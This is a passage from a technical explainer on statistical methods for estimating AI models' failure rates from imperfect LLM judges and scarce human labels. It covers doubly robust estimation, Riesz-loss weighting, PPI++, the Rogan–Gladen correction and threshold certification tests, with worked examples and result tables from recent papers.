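A second classifier can predict which source outputs received a label, and dividing one result by the other gives the weight.

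Small errors in these classifiers can become large errors in the weight. With equal sample sizes, changing p from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the density ratio. Estimating π as 0.05 when it is 0.10 doubles the weight again. A richer description of the text makes it easier for the first classifier to separate the two samples, so more outputs get probabilities near 0 or 1.

Guerdan and colleagues instead learn the whole weight in one step. They look for the function w that minimises

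(average of R × w(X)² over the source) − 2 × (average of w(X) over the target).

This is a Riesz loss, named after a theorem about writing one kind of average as a weighted version of another. Minimizing it gives the correct weights, as the example shows. Long transcripts make up 20% of the source and 80% of the target, and half of those in the source have labels, so they contribute 0.1w² − 1.6w to the loss. This is smallest at w = 8, the correct weight. The short chats contribute 0.72w² − 0.4w, which is smallest at w ≈ 0.28.

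The loss contains no division, and it uses only the record of which outputs have labels, not the labels themselves. It penalizes large weights by squaring them, so the fitted function gives an output a large weight only if the target contains enough similar outputs to offset the penalty. As with cross-fitting, the evaluator trains both f and w without the fold they are applied to.

### Why intervals need more than one good model

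The bias has the same product form as before. If ŵ is the learned weight and w the correct one, it is

bias = E[ (ŵ(X)/w(X) − 1) × (m(X) − f(X)) ], averaged over the target.

Suppose the developer forgets to account for the non-response and weights by the density ratio alone. The weights are then 10% too small for short chats and 50% too small for long transcripts. If the predictions are exact for short chats and one point too low for long transcripts, the bias is 0.8 × (−0.5) × 1 = −0.4 points.

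The estimate is consistent if this product goes to zero as the samples grow, so one good model is enough. But the width of a confidence interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, and if the bias shrinks no faster than that, the interval stays off centre however much data the evaluator collects. Guerdan's theorem therefore requires the typical error of the predictions times the typical error of the weights to shrink faster than 1/√n.

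This condition holds if both errors shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4), which many flexible learning methods can achieve if the functions they learn are smooth enough. How much faster the errors shrink still affects coverage. The table shows the coverage of a nominal 95% interval when both errors shrink at the same rate, the standard error is exactly 1/√n, and the bias is as large as the product of the errors allows.

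| Each error shrinks like | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n^0.20 | 65% | 29% | 2% |
| 1/n^0.25 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 1/n^0.30 | 90% | 93% | 94% |

The estimate is consistent in all three rows. In the top row, it approaches the true value as outputs are added, but the interval becomes almost certain to exclude that value because it narrows faster than the bias shrinks.

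Suppose one model is wrong, for example because the weights ignore a feature that matters. Its error never falls below some fixed size, so the other model's error has to shrink faster than 1/√n on its own. Even in a correctly specified regression with a handful of coefficients, the error shrinks only at the rate 1/√n, and in a flexible model it shrinks more slowly. Guerdan's theorem therefore requires both errors to go to zero, in addition to the condition on their product. The guarantee that either model may be wrong applies to the estimate's convergence to the true value, but not to the validity of the usual confidence interval.

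In practice, a doubly robust interval can keep its coverage when one of its two models is wrong. In *Rescuing double robustness*, Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2026) repeated Kang and Schafer's simulation and recorded coverage. They note that theory guarantees coverage only when both models are right, but with one wrong, the intervals still covered the truth 95% to 97% of the time. The correct model in each case was a regression on four variables, which is about as easy to learn as a model can be. This is therefore the most favourable version of the problem, and a model that has to learn from text will not do as well.

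### A test with persona ratings

Guerdan and colleagues wanted to estimate how a particular group of people would rate an AI system, using ratings from a different group about different conversations, with some raters dropping out. Their automated scores are persona ratings, which come from prompting a language model to rate a response as a person of a given age, gender or background would. The prediction model uses this rating as a feature, along with the rater's characteristics and a numerical summary of the text.

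They tested the method on three datasets, only one of which has human ratings:

- In the fully synthetic dataset, the team generated everything, so it knew the correct weights and predictions.
- PRISM supplied 1,000 real conversations, but GPT-5 produced the "human" ratings of helpfulness, from 1 to 100. The persona ratings were the same ratings with added error. The source contained conversations in which people had been asked to raise controversial topics, and the target contained unguided ones.
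- DICES supplied 300 real conversations with 25 real human ratings of harmfulness each, from 1 to 4. The persona ratings in the main test were again the human ratings with added error. The source conversations each showed one type of harm, and the target conversations showed several.

For PRISM and DICES, the team also shifted the raters' demographics from those of the DICES raters towards those of the US census, and hid some ratings to imitate dropout. It varied the size of the shift, the amount of dropout and the quality of the persona ratings, with 40 trials per setting. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over all settings.

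| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the source ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Average prediction, no correction | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Recalibrated PPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weight from two models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weight from the Riesz loss | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ fails almost completely because it treats the labelled outputs as a random sample of the target population. Recalibrated PPI makes the same assumption but does better because it trains its predictions on the labels and the features, which removes part of the shift before any correction.

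The last two rows use the same doubly robust formula but learn the weights differently. On DICES, that difference raised coverage from 32% to 86%. With the weights that gave 32%, the doubly robust estimator did worse than recalibrated PPI, which uses no weights. An evaluator who adopts the formula but learns the weights carelessly may gain nothing from it.

Part of the improvement comes from wider intervals. The intervals with Riesz weights were 24% wider than those from recalibrated PPI on PRISM and about 80% wider on DICES. They were also better centred, since the average error fell from 0.63 to 0.46 on PRISM's 100-point scale and from 0.04 to 0.02 on the four-point scale of DICES. On the synthetic data, coverage of 100% suggests that the intervals were wider than necessary. Their half-width was nearly five times the average error, compared with a normal ratio of about two and a half.

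The 86% figure deserves the most weight because it is the only one based on what people said. It is an average that includes severe shifts, and coverage was close to nominal in the milder settings. With 40 trials, the coverage measured in any one setting is uncertain by about 3.5 points even when the true coverage is 95%, so it is hard to tell exactly where the method starts to fail.

Better persona ratings improved coverage, which reached its nominal level on PRISM and DICES when the artificial ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ones. Real judges' ratings were much less correlated with human ratings. On DICES, the correlation was 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. Even so, coverage with several of the real judges was comparable to coverage with artificial ratings at a correlation of 0.6, and with every judge it was clearly higher than for recalibrated PPI.

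Real studies have dropout on the scale of the simulations. The original DICES study excluded 19 of 123 raters for failing attention checks, and 104 of the 1,500 PRISM participants provided no ratings after the first survey. At such rates in the simulations, recalibrated PPI already missed the true value far too often. But the simulated dropout depended on features that the estimator could use or approximate. Nobody has tested this setting with dropout that no feature captures.

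### Reusing another model's outputs

A new model is another kind of target population. Suppose an evaluator has thousands of logged outputs from the current model, with judge scores and some labels, and wants to know how a successor would perform. The evaluator can weight each logged output by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, as in importance sampling, except that nobody chose the old model to resemble the new one.

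In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared 13 ways of doing this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five configurations answered every prompt, one of which, Llama 3.3 70B, produced the logged outputs. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a configuration told to be confusing and unhelpful. GPT-5 scored every response, and its scores stood in for human labels. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model.

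Landesberg and Narayan compared doubly robust estimation with a simpler method, which they call the direct method. The direct method took fresh outputs from the new configuration, converted their judge scores into predicted GPT-5 scores and averaged them. Doubly robust estimation combined judged outputs from the new configuration with a weighted correction from the logged ones. Averaged over all sample sizes and labelling budgets, the direct method ranked 94.4% of pairs of configurations correctly and the best doubly robust version 94.1%, although Landesberg and Narayan had expected doubly robust estimation to perform best. Weighting the logged outputs alone ranked 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

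The failure comes from the weights, each of which is a product with one factor per token of the response. If the new model gave each token of a 500-token response a probability 1% lower than the old model did, the response would have a weight of 0.007. Small differences in style therefore leave a few logged responses with nearly all the weight. For the configuration with the modified prompt, the effective sample size was 0.6% of the logged outputs, or about 30 responses.

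To repair this, Landesberg and Narayan replaced the raw weights with smoother ones that depend only on the judge's score.

| New configuration | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, smoothed weights | Logged outputs typical of the new configuration | Inflation of the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 times |
| Modified prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 times |
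| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 times |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 times |

After smoothing, the effective sample size was 95.4% of the actual sample size, but the rankings were still no better than guesses. Effective sample size measures only how equal the weights are. At 95.4%, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.22 around their mean of 1, so the weighted average can differ from the old model's average score by at most 0.22 standard deviations of the scores. Smoothing therefore produced a precise estimate of something close to the old model's performance.

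The effective sample size cannot detect missing overlap, because it is calculated only from outputs in the source. Suppose a tenth of the target conversations are in a language that never occurs in the source, and the rest match the source perfectly. All source outputs then have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 100% of the actual sample size, even though a tenth of the target has no counterpart among the labelled outputs.

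Landesberg and Narayan therefore propose a diagnostic that starts from the target. They define a response as typical of the new configuration if its average probability per token falls within the range of the most probable 90% of that configuration's own responses. Then they count how many of the logged responses are typical in this sense, and advise against relying on logged outputs when the share is below 70%. They also derive a lower limit for the standard error of any weighted estimate:

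standard error ≥ (σ/√n) × (0.9/√β) × √(1 + χ²).

Here β is the share of logged responses that are typical of the new configuration, σ is the smallest spread of scores for any typical response, and χ² measures how differently the two models distribute probability within the typical range. Smoothing cannot get below this limit without adding bias.

The share β seems to account for less of the inflation than the mismatch inside the typical range does. For the larger Llama, 0.9/√0.19 is about 2, while the published inflation is 24. If the inflation is the product of the last two factors, as the formula suggests, most of it comes from the mismatch. The configuration with the modified prompt has the highest β of the three that really differ from the source, and also the highest inflation. A low share is therefore a good reason to distrust the weights, but they may be unusable even when the share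 is high.

The probabilities themselves were evidently unreliable too, perhaps because the hosting service processed the text slightly differently when scoring it than when generating it. A copy of the same model should have an effective sample size of 100% with raw weights and a typical share of 90%, but the measured values were 26.2% and 79.6%. Landesberg and Narayan say that they cannot separate the effects of unreliable probabilities from those of poor overlap. They also report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer probabilities for a given text from their chat models, which rules the method out for many evaluations.

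The near tie between 94.1% and 94.4% is weaker evidence against doubly robust estimation than it appears. In this benchmark, the correction used the difference between two versions of the same calibrated judge score, one fitted to all labels and one cross-fitted, instead of using the GPT-5 scores of the logged responses directly. This difference is usually tiny, so with smoothed weights the doubly robust estimate was bound to be close to the direct one. With raw weights, even these tiny differences reduced the share of correctly ranked pairs to 79%.

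The practical advice still holds for an evaluator who can run the new model. Generating outputs costs little compared with labelling them, and fresh outputs need no weights. If people label a random share of them, the direct method with a residual correction is the doubly robust estimator of the earlier sections, with known labelling probabilities.

### Auditing the residuals

The direct method assumes that a calibration learned on one model's outputs also holds for another's. This assumption can fail even when the prompts are identical, because a new model may write in a style that the judge overrates. Adding response length to the calibration raised the direct method's share of correctly ranked pairs from 91.8% to 94.4%, which suggests that the judge's treatment of long answers was part of the problem.

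Landesberg and Narayan test the assumption with a small labelled sample from each new model, and recommend 50 to 200 labels. The error of the direct estimate for a model equals the average residual over that model's outputs, so they check whether the average residual in the sample is compatible with zero. If it isn't, the evaluator recalibrates or declines to report a score for that model.

Three of the four new configurations passed. The unhelpful one failed clearly, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the judge had scored its confusing answers far too high. The ranking did not change, since this configuration still came last, but its estimated score was badly wrong. In a separate test on programming tasks, the audit also showed that GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065.

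An audit can easily detect an error of 0.31, but when failure rates are a few percent, much smaller errors matter and are harder to detect. With the calibrated predictions of the running example, residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the average of 200 residuals has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the calibration understated the new model's failure rate by two points, a serious error when the rate is 5%, it would still pass the audit nearly two thirds of the time. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the average. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately at different levels of the judge's score, but this leaves fewer labels for each check.

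If the same labels are a random sample of the new model's outputs, the evaluator can make better use of them by adding their average residual to the estimate, whether or not it differs significantly from zero. The result is then valid without the assumption that the audit tests, and its interval reflects how few labels there are. Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction for models that fail the audit, though they prefer to recalibrate. Models that pass need it too, because a small audit can miss a bias, which would then remain in the uncorrected estimate.

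### When both models are wrong

An evaluator who can't get any labels from the target population has to rely on learned predictions and learned weights, and both will probably be somewhat wrong. In Kang and Schafer's simulation, the standard cautionary example, the doubly robust estimate did far worse than a plain average of the predictions when both were somewhat wrong.

Testa and colleagues repeated the simulation and found the same with both 200 and 1,000 units. The true mean is 210, and both models are wrong throughout. Coverage and width are for nominal 95% intervals with 1,000 units.

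| Method | Typical error, 200 units | Typical error, 1,000 units | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the predictions | 3.3 | 1.7 | 82.1% | 4.6 |
| Weighted labels | 9.7 | 11.1 | 100% | 151 |
| Doubly robust | 21.9 | 77.6 | 72.2% | 43.5 |
| Doubly robust, clipped | 3.8 | 2.2 | 96.6% | 43.5 |

More data made the doubly robust estimate worse, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a unit whose outcome was recorded even though the model gave that a probability near zero. That unit's enormous weight then dominates the correction. The typical error depends so much on a few datasets with very large errors that Kang and Schafer's figure for 1,000 units was twice as high.

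The fourth method is Testa's proposal for a safer estimator. It starts by splitting the doubly robust formula into three parts:

θ̂ = A + B − C,

where A is the average prediction over all outputs, B is the weighted average of the labels, and C is the weighted average of the predictions for the labelled outputs. If the weights are right, C equals A on average and the formula leaves B, which is then correct. If the predictions are right, C equals B on average and the formula leaves A. When both are wrong, C may match neither, and the difference can push the estimate far away from both A and B.

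The remedy is to clip C so that the estimate stays within a chosen slack of the range between A and B. The error then never exceeds the larger of the two simple estimates' errors by more than the slack. If both models converge to the truth quickly enough, the clipping has no effect in large samples, and the estimator is as precise as the ordinary one.

Clipping mainly protects against extreme errors. If A and B are both too low, the clipped estimate is too low as well. Its coverage in the table is good, but its interval is as wide as the unclipped one. The half-width is about ten times the typical error, so the interval contains the true value but does little to narrow down where it is.

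The slack is also hard to choose for failure rates. Testa and colleagues recommend a default of σ log(n)/n^(1/4), where σ is a scale factor estimated from the data. If σ is the standard deviation of the labels, the slack would be about 20 percentage points for the 10,500 outputs of the running example, and clipping would almost never change an estimated failure rate near 5%. Setting the slack to zero gives the strongest protection but also clips estimates that are fine. When the weights are right, B and the doubly robust estimate both scatter around the truth, so the doubly robust estimate will often fall just outside the range between A and B by chance.

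Comparing C with A helps check the weights, even if the evaluator never clips them. Both use only predictions, so the evaluator can compare them before seeing any label that was not used to train the prediction model. In the example with short chats and long transcripts, suppose the model predicts the true rates of 2% and 10%. A is then 8.4%, but if the developer forgets to account for non-response, C averages only 4.4%. A gap that large means that the weighted source differs from the target in ways that affect the predictions. A small gap is less informative, because a feature that the model ignores can differ greatly between the weighted source and the target without affecting either number.

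## Correcting through the judge's error rates

An evaluator who has no labels from the target population can carry over the judge's error rates instead of learning predictions and weights. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new outputs as on the old ones, the evaluator can use them to calculate the new failure rate from the judge's flag rate. Epidemiologists have long estimated disease prevalence this way from imperfect screening tests. In AI evaluation, this method is the main alternative to the doubly robust estimator, and Lee and colleagues recommend it even when the labels are a random sample of the target.

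### Inverting the flag rate

The judge's expected flag rate p is made up of caught failures and false alarms. Grouping the terms that contain θ gives

p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, with J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J is Youden's index, a standard summary of how well a test separates two groups. It equals the flag rate among failures minus the flag rate among non-failures, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both equally often. When the failure rate rises by one point, the flag rate rises by only J points. Solving for θ gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

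θ̂ = (p̂ + specificity − 1) / J.

The numerator is the flag rate minus the flag rate expected if nothing failed. Dividing by J scales this difference up to an estimate of the failure rate.

In the running example, J is 0.75 and the flag rate is 8.75%, so the formula gives (8.75 − 5)/0.75 = 5%, the true rate. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both error rates from labels. In the earlier draw of 500 labels, the judge flagged 20 of the 25 failures and 24 of the 475 non-failures. These counts give a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 94.95% and an estimated failure rate of 4.93%.

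The uncertainty comes from the flag rate and from both error rates. If n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labelled failures and non-failures, and the flag rate comes from U unlabelled outputs, the variance in large samples is

[ p(1 − p)/U + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁ ] / J².

In the example, the corrected estimate's standard error is 1.43 percentage points, compared with 0.80 for the tuned doubly robust estimate and 0.97 for the human labels alone. Most of this error comes from uncertainty in the false alarm rate. Even with 475 non-failures, that rate has a standard error of one point, and dividing by J raises it to about 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of labels to improve coverage in small samples. It runs from 2.1% to 7.9%, compared with 3.4% to 6.6%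 for the tuned estimate.

Dividing by J matters much more with a poor judge. At J = 0.2, every error in the numerator becomes five times as large.

### Why it is less precise

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, rewrites the formula in a way that explains the loss. If the evaluator estimates both error rates from one set of labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate equals

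(average label) + (1/J) × (flag rate among unlabelled outputs − flag rate among labelled outputs).

This has the same form as PPI++, but with 1/J as the weight on the judge's verdict. In the running example that weight is 1.33, while the weight that minimises the variance is about 0.45. If the labelled sample happens to contain too many flagged outputs, the Rogan–Gladen formula therefore corrects for this about three times as strongly as it should.

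Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a higher variance than plain PPI with raw verdicts, unless the judge is perfect. They also simulated judges on 2,000 outputs, of which people had labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With only 1% of outputs labelled, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was also considerably biased. On the Chatbot Arena comparisons with Claude Opus 4, its 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, compared with 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were too wide to be very informative.

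Modelling the judge's errors does not in itself reduce precision. Chen and colleagues also fitted the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood, choosing the three values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. This estimator reaches the efficiency bound, as PPI++ does. The Rogan–Gladen formula does not reach it because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out how many of the labelled outputs were failures.

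Lee and colleagues work out when the formula gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels without a judge. With an unlimited supply of judged outputs, their condition amounts to ρ² ≥ 0.5, where ρ is the correlation between label and verdict. ρ² is only 0.33 for the judge in the running example, and at most 0.5 for any judge to which Dorner and colleagues' limit applies. Lee's team tested seven judges against this condition using Chatbot Arena votes on the old model Alpaca-13B, and none met it for any win rate. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer, and on the AlpacaEval benchmark even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

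### When the failure rate changes

Ignoring the share of failures among the labels also makes the formula useful, because that share describes the population that supplied the labels and can be wrong for a new one. Suppose the evaluator has 500 labels from a model that failed 5% of the time, and now runs the judge on a new model's outputs without labelling any of them. The judge still has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The table shows the average estimate that each correction, learned on the old model, would give for the new one.

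| True rate of the new model | Flag rate | Raw verdicts minus 3.75 points | PPI++ with the old weight | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 1% |
| 2.5% | 6.9% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 20% |

The average correction of 3.75 points is right only at the old failure rate, because when a model fails less often, the judge has more chances to raise false alarms and fewer to miss failures. Tuning makes the problem worse, since a small weight on the verdicts keeps the estimate close to the old 5%. PPI++ was never meant for reusing old labels, but developers who release models often will be tempted to do so, and the Rogan–Gladen formula is the only one of the three methods that allows it here.

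Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They fixed the true accuracy of the test outputs at 50% and varied that of the labelled outputs from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while the difference estimator used in PPI and an estimator based on the share of failures among flagged outputs did not. The simulation assumes, as the method requires, that the verdict depends only on the true label and chance. Lee and colleagues argue that this is plausible when the evaluator uses the same judge and prompt throughout.

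Under that assumption, the labelled sample can contain any share of failures, so an evaluator can add known failures from red-teaming to measure sensitivity more precisely. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample and then choosing how many failures and non-failures to include. Their rule shortened the intervals in simulations, but it would make practically no difference in the running example, where the standard error stays at 1.43 points. Choosing these outputs by the judge's verdict without reweighting distorts both error rates, as it did in FAR.AI's balanced sample.

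An unbiased estimate can still be too imprecise to use. For the new model with a 1% failure rate, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the rate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the estimate would be negative in nearly half of such studies, because the flag rate would fall below the estimated false alarm rate. Judging more outputs would hardly help, since most of the error comes from estimating the false alarm rate on the 475 labelled non-failures.

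### When two models share a correction

Fiedler tested whether a judge's error rates carry over from one model to another. The test used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, and two small models of similar ability, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Here a label of 1 means a correct answer, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

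Labels came from a random third of the questions, and the rest were the test set. The shared correction applied the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models, as a developer might when comparing a new model with an older one whose answers are already labeled.

In biology, the judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma 3 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.25) and 0.38 on Qwen (0.28 to 0.49). For the Gemma 4 judge, J was 0.18 on Gemma 3 (0.03 to 0.34) and 0.53 on Qwen (0.42 to 0.64). Most of the gap arose because the judges rejected more of Gemma 3's correct answers. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's.

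Gemma 3's true accuracy on the biology test questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table gives estimates of this difference in points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
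| PPI++, separate labels, same total as the shared correction | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| PPI++, separate labels, twice the total | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

The raw verdicts ranked the models in the wrong order, and the shared correction made the error about 1.6 to 2.2 times as large. With Mistral Large as judge, the shared correction estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24.4%, when the true figure was 76.6%. Measuring the error rates separately removed the false confidence, but a J near zero made the intervals too wide to be useful.

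PPI++ found the right order but overstated the difference, and three of its four intervals exclude the true value. The single random split of the questions may be one reason. PPI++ gives little weight to judges this poor, so its estimates depend mostly on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma 3 may by chance have had a larger lead. The estimates for both judges use the same labels, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

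The mathematics questions are a better guide to ordinary cases, because the judges were more accurate there. J for the two models was 0.40 and 0.52 with Mistral Large as the judge, and 0.64 and 0.67 with Gemma 4. Neither judge showed a statistically clear difference in J between the models. The models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points (3.0 to 15.6) with one judge and 5.7 points (1.0 to 10.6) with the other. PPI++ gave differences of less than one point, with intervals that included zero.

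Fiedler's formula for the bias shows why a small mismatch is enough. If the evaluator estimates the rate for model A with error rates from model B, the result is off by

[ θ_A × (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B) − (1 − θ_A) × (specificity on A − specificity on B) ] / J_B.

When failures are rare, the accuracy of the corrected estimate depends almost entirely on getting the judge's specificity right. If the judge's specificity is 94% on a new model and the evaluator assumes 95%, an estimated failure rate near 5% will be 1.3 percentage points too high. Overstating sensitivity by five percentage points lowers the estimate by only 0.3 points.

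Simulations in the same paper show that the bias of a shared correction grows as the judge's J differs more between models. The two simulated models differed in accuracy by five points, and the judge had J = 0.3 on one of them. As J on the other rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the shared correction ended up with more bias and worse coverage than the raw verdicts. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to 95% coverage.

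Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and distrusting a shared correction when that difference is large. But equal values of J do not rule out a large bias. Suppose a judge is stricter with a new model, so that its sensitivity rises from 80% to 85% and its specificity falls from 95% to 90%. J is still 0.75, but both changes raise the flag rate. For a true failure rate of 5%, the flag rate would be 13.75% and the old correction would give an estimate of 11.7%.

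Something like this seems to have happened on the engineering questions. Mistral Large's specificity was 15.9 points lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, and its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points (12.2 to 31.9) when the true difference was 1.2. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately across models, which Fiedler's reporting checklist also makes possible.

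These results come from two small models on one benchmark, and hiding the final answer made the judges' task harder than usual. On safety outputs, FAR.AI's scorers had similar miss rates on two models, but they missed a larger share of jailbreaks in biology than in cybersecurity. Their overall sensitivity would therefore change if a new model failed mainly on biology requests, even if their miss rate within each subject stayed the same.

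An evaluator needs labels from the new model to check whether the judge's error rates carry over to it. If the evaluator collected those labels at random, they can be used directly in the doubly robust correction, like labels from a residual audit. The shared correction is mainly useful when such labels are unavailable, but then the evaluator cannot check its assumption that the error rates carry over.

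### Adding bounds on the judge's errors

An evaluator who knew the judge's error rates exactly would need few human labels. In *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get some of this benefit from partial knowledge, such as a range for the false alarm rate.

Their starting point is the joint maximum likelihood fit that Chen and colleagues showed to be as precise as PPI++. Let s be the sensitivity and a the false alarm rate. A labelled output is a caught failure with probability θs, a miss with probability θ(1 − s), a false alarm with probability (1 − θ)a and a correct pass with probability (1 − θ)(1 − a). An unlabelled output is flagged with probability p = θs + (1 − θ)a. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities over all outputs gives the log-likelihood:

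n₁₁ log(θs) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − s)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)a) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − a)) + F log p + (U − F) log(1 − p).

The four counts n cover the labelled outputs and are indexed first by the human label, then by the judge's verdict. F is the number of flags among the U unlabelled outputs. The algorithm starts from the judge's error rates on the labelled outputs and moves all three values in small steps that increase the likelihood. If s or a leaves its permitted range, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest bound.

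The paper's theorems cover the extreme case in which the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single value. If those values are right, the variance in large samples equals the variance from the n human labels alone, divided by 1 + (U/n)ρ². In the running example, this would lower the standard error from 0.80 to 0.35 points, which would take more than 3,800 labels using human labels alone.

If the assumed values are wrong, the estimate has a bias that does not shrink with more data. In the running example, assuming a false alarm rate of 6% when it is 5% would lower the estimated failure rate by about 1.1 percentage points. Assuming a sensitivity of 90% instead of 80% would lower it by about half a point. An error of about two thirds of a point in the false alarm rate is enough to cancel the gain in precision, and 475 labelled non-failures are too few to estimate that rate so precisely.

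Wider bounds reduce this risk but also the benefit. In the paper's first version, the bounds came from outside knowledge, such as earlier tests of the judge. In a simulation with 50 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, the method had lower error than PPI++ when the bounds contained the judge's true error rates. With narrow bounds centred far from the true rates, it did no better than PPI++ or did worse. Wider bounds were less affected by poor centring.

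The revised version computes the bounds from the same human labels that enter the likelihood. This avoids relying on another population but adds no new information about the judge, and the gains are modest. Shen and colleagues tested it on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, where they estimated how often a small model misclassified a comment. They also used SafeRLHF, which has human safety labels for answers from Alpaca-7B. On both, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++, roughly the reduction that 10% more labels would give.

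Fitting the model separately in groups with different judge confidence raised the improvement to as much as 23% on Jigsaw and over 30% on SafeRLHF when labels were few. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover bounds estimated from the same labels. Their main experiments also measure the error of the estimate rather than the coverage of an interval, so they give an evaluator little basis for certifying a model with this method.

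### Testing whether a rate is below a threshold

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether a failure rate is below an agreed limit, α. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Rogan–Gladen idea to test this. The test assumes that the model is unsafe, with a failure rate of at least α, and certifies the model only if the data provide strong enough evidence against this assumption.

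The evaluator estimates the judge's error rates from human labels and converts the limit on failures into a limit on flags:

α′ = (1 − specificity) + J × α.

Because the error rates are uncertain, the flag rate has to fall below α′ by a safety margin. For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model that fails at exactly the limit, the margin is 1.645 times

√[ α′(1 − α′)/U + α² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀ ].

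Suppose the limit in the running example is 8%. The corresponding flag rate is 5% + 0.75 × 8% = 11%, and the margin is 1.9 points, so the model passes if the judge flags less than about 9.1% of outputs. The expected flag rate is 8.75%, so the model passes if the estimates equal their true values. But by the paper's formula, it would pass in only about 61% of studies. It would pass in about 85% with a standard test on the 500 human labels alone, and in more than 95% with a test based on the tuned doubly robust estimate.

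The theorem in *Noisy but Valid* bounds the risk of false certification by the chosen 5% plus an error that shrinks as the square roots of the numbers of verdicts, labelled failures and labelled non-failures grow. This is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee claimed in the abstract, and with 25 labelled failures the error could be large. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may be poor when failures are rare or labels very few, and suggest exact binomial bounds for those cases.

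They also derive the condition under which their test has more power than one using human labels alone, meaning a better chance of certifying a safe model. For a model whose failure rate is close to the limit, the condition is again ρ² > 0.5. In experiments on Jigsaw, SafeRLHF and a set of posts labelled for hate speech, the rate of false certification stayed near the intended 5%. With good judges, the test certified safe models more often than a test using human labels alone. Tests based on PPI usually did even better, especially with poor judges, but none came close to one given the judge's exact error rates.

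Feng and colleagues accept the lower power because their method shows how the judge errs, which helps evaluators choose a better judge. But evaluators can get this information without losing power if they estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the same labels and report them next to a doubly robust estimate.

The test also assumes that the labels and the verdicts are about the same model. Suppose an evaluator reuses old labels for a new model that fails 8% of the time, exactly at the limit. If the judge catches 60% of the new model's failures instead of 80%, the expected flag rate is 9.4% instead of 11%, and the test would certify the model in about 39% of studies instead of the intended 5%.

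## Errors the estimator cannot remove

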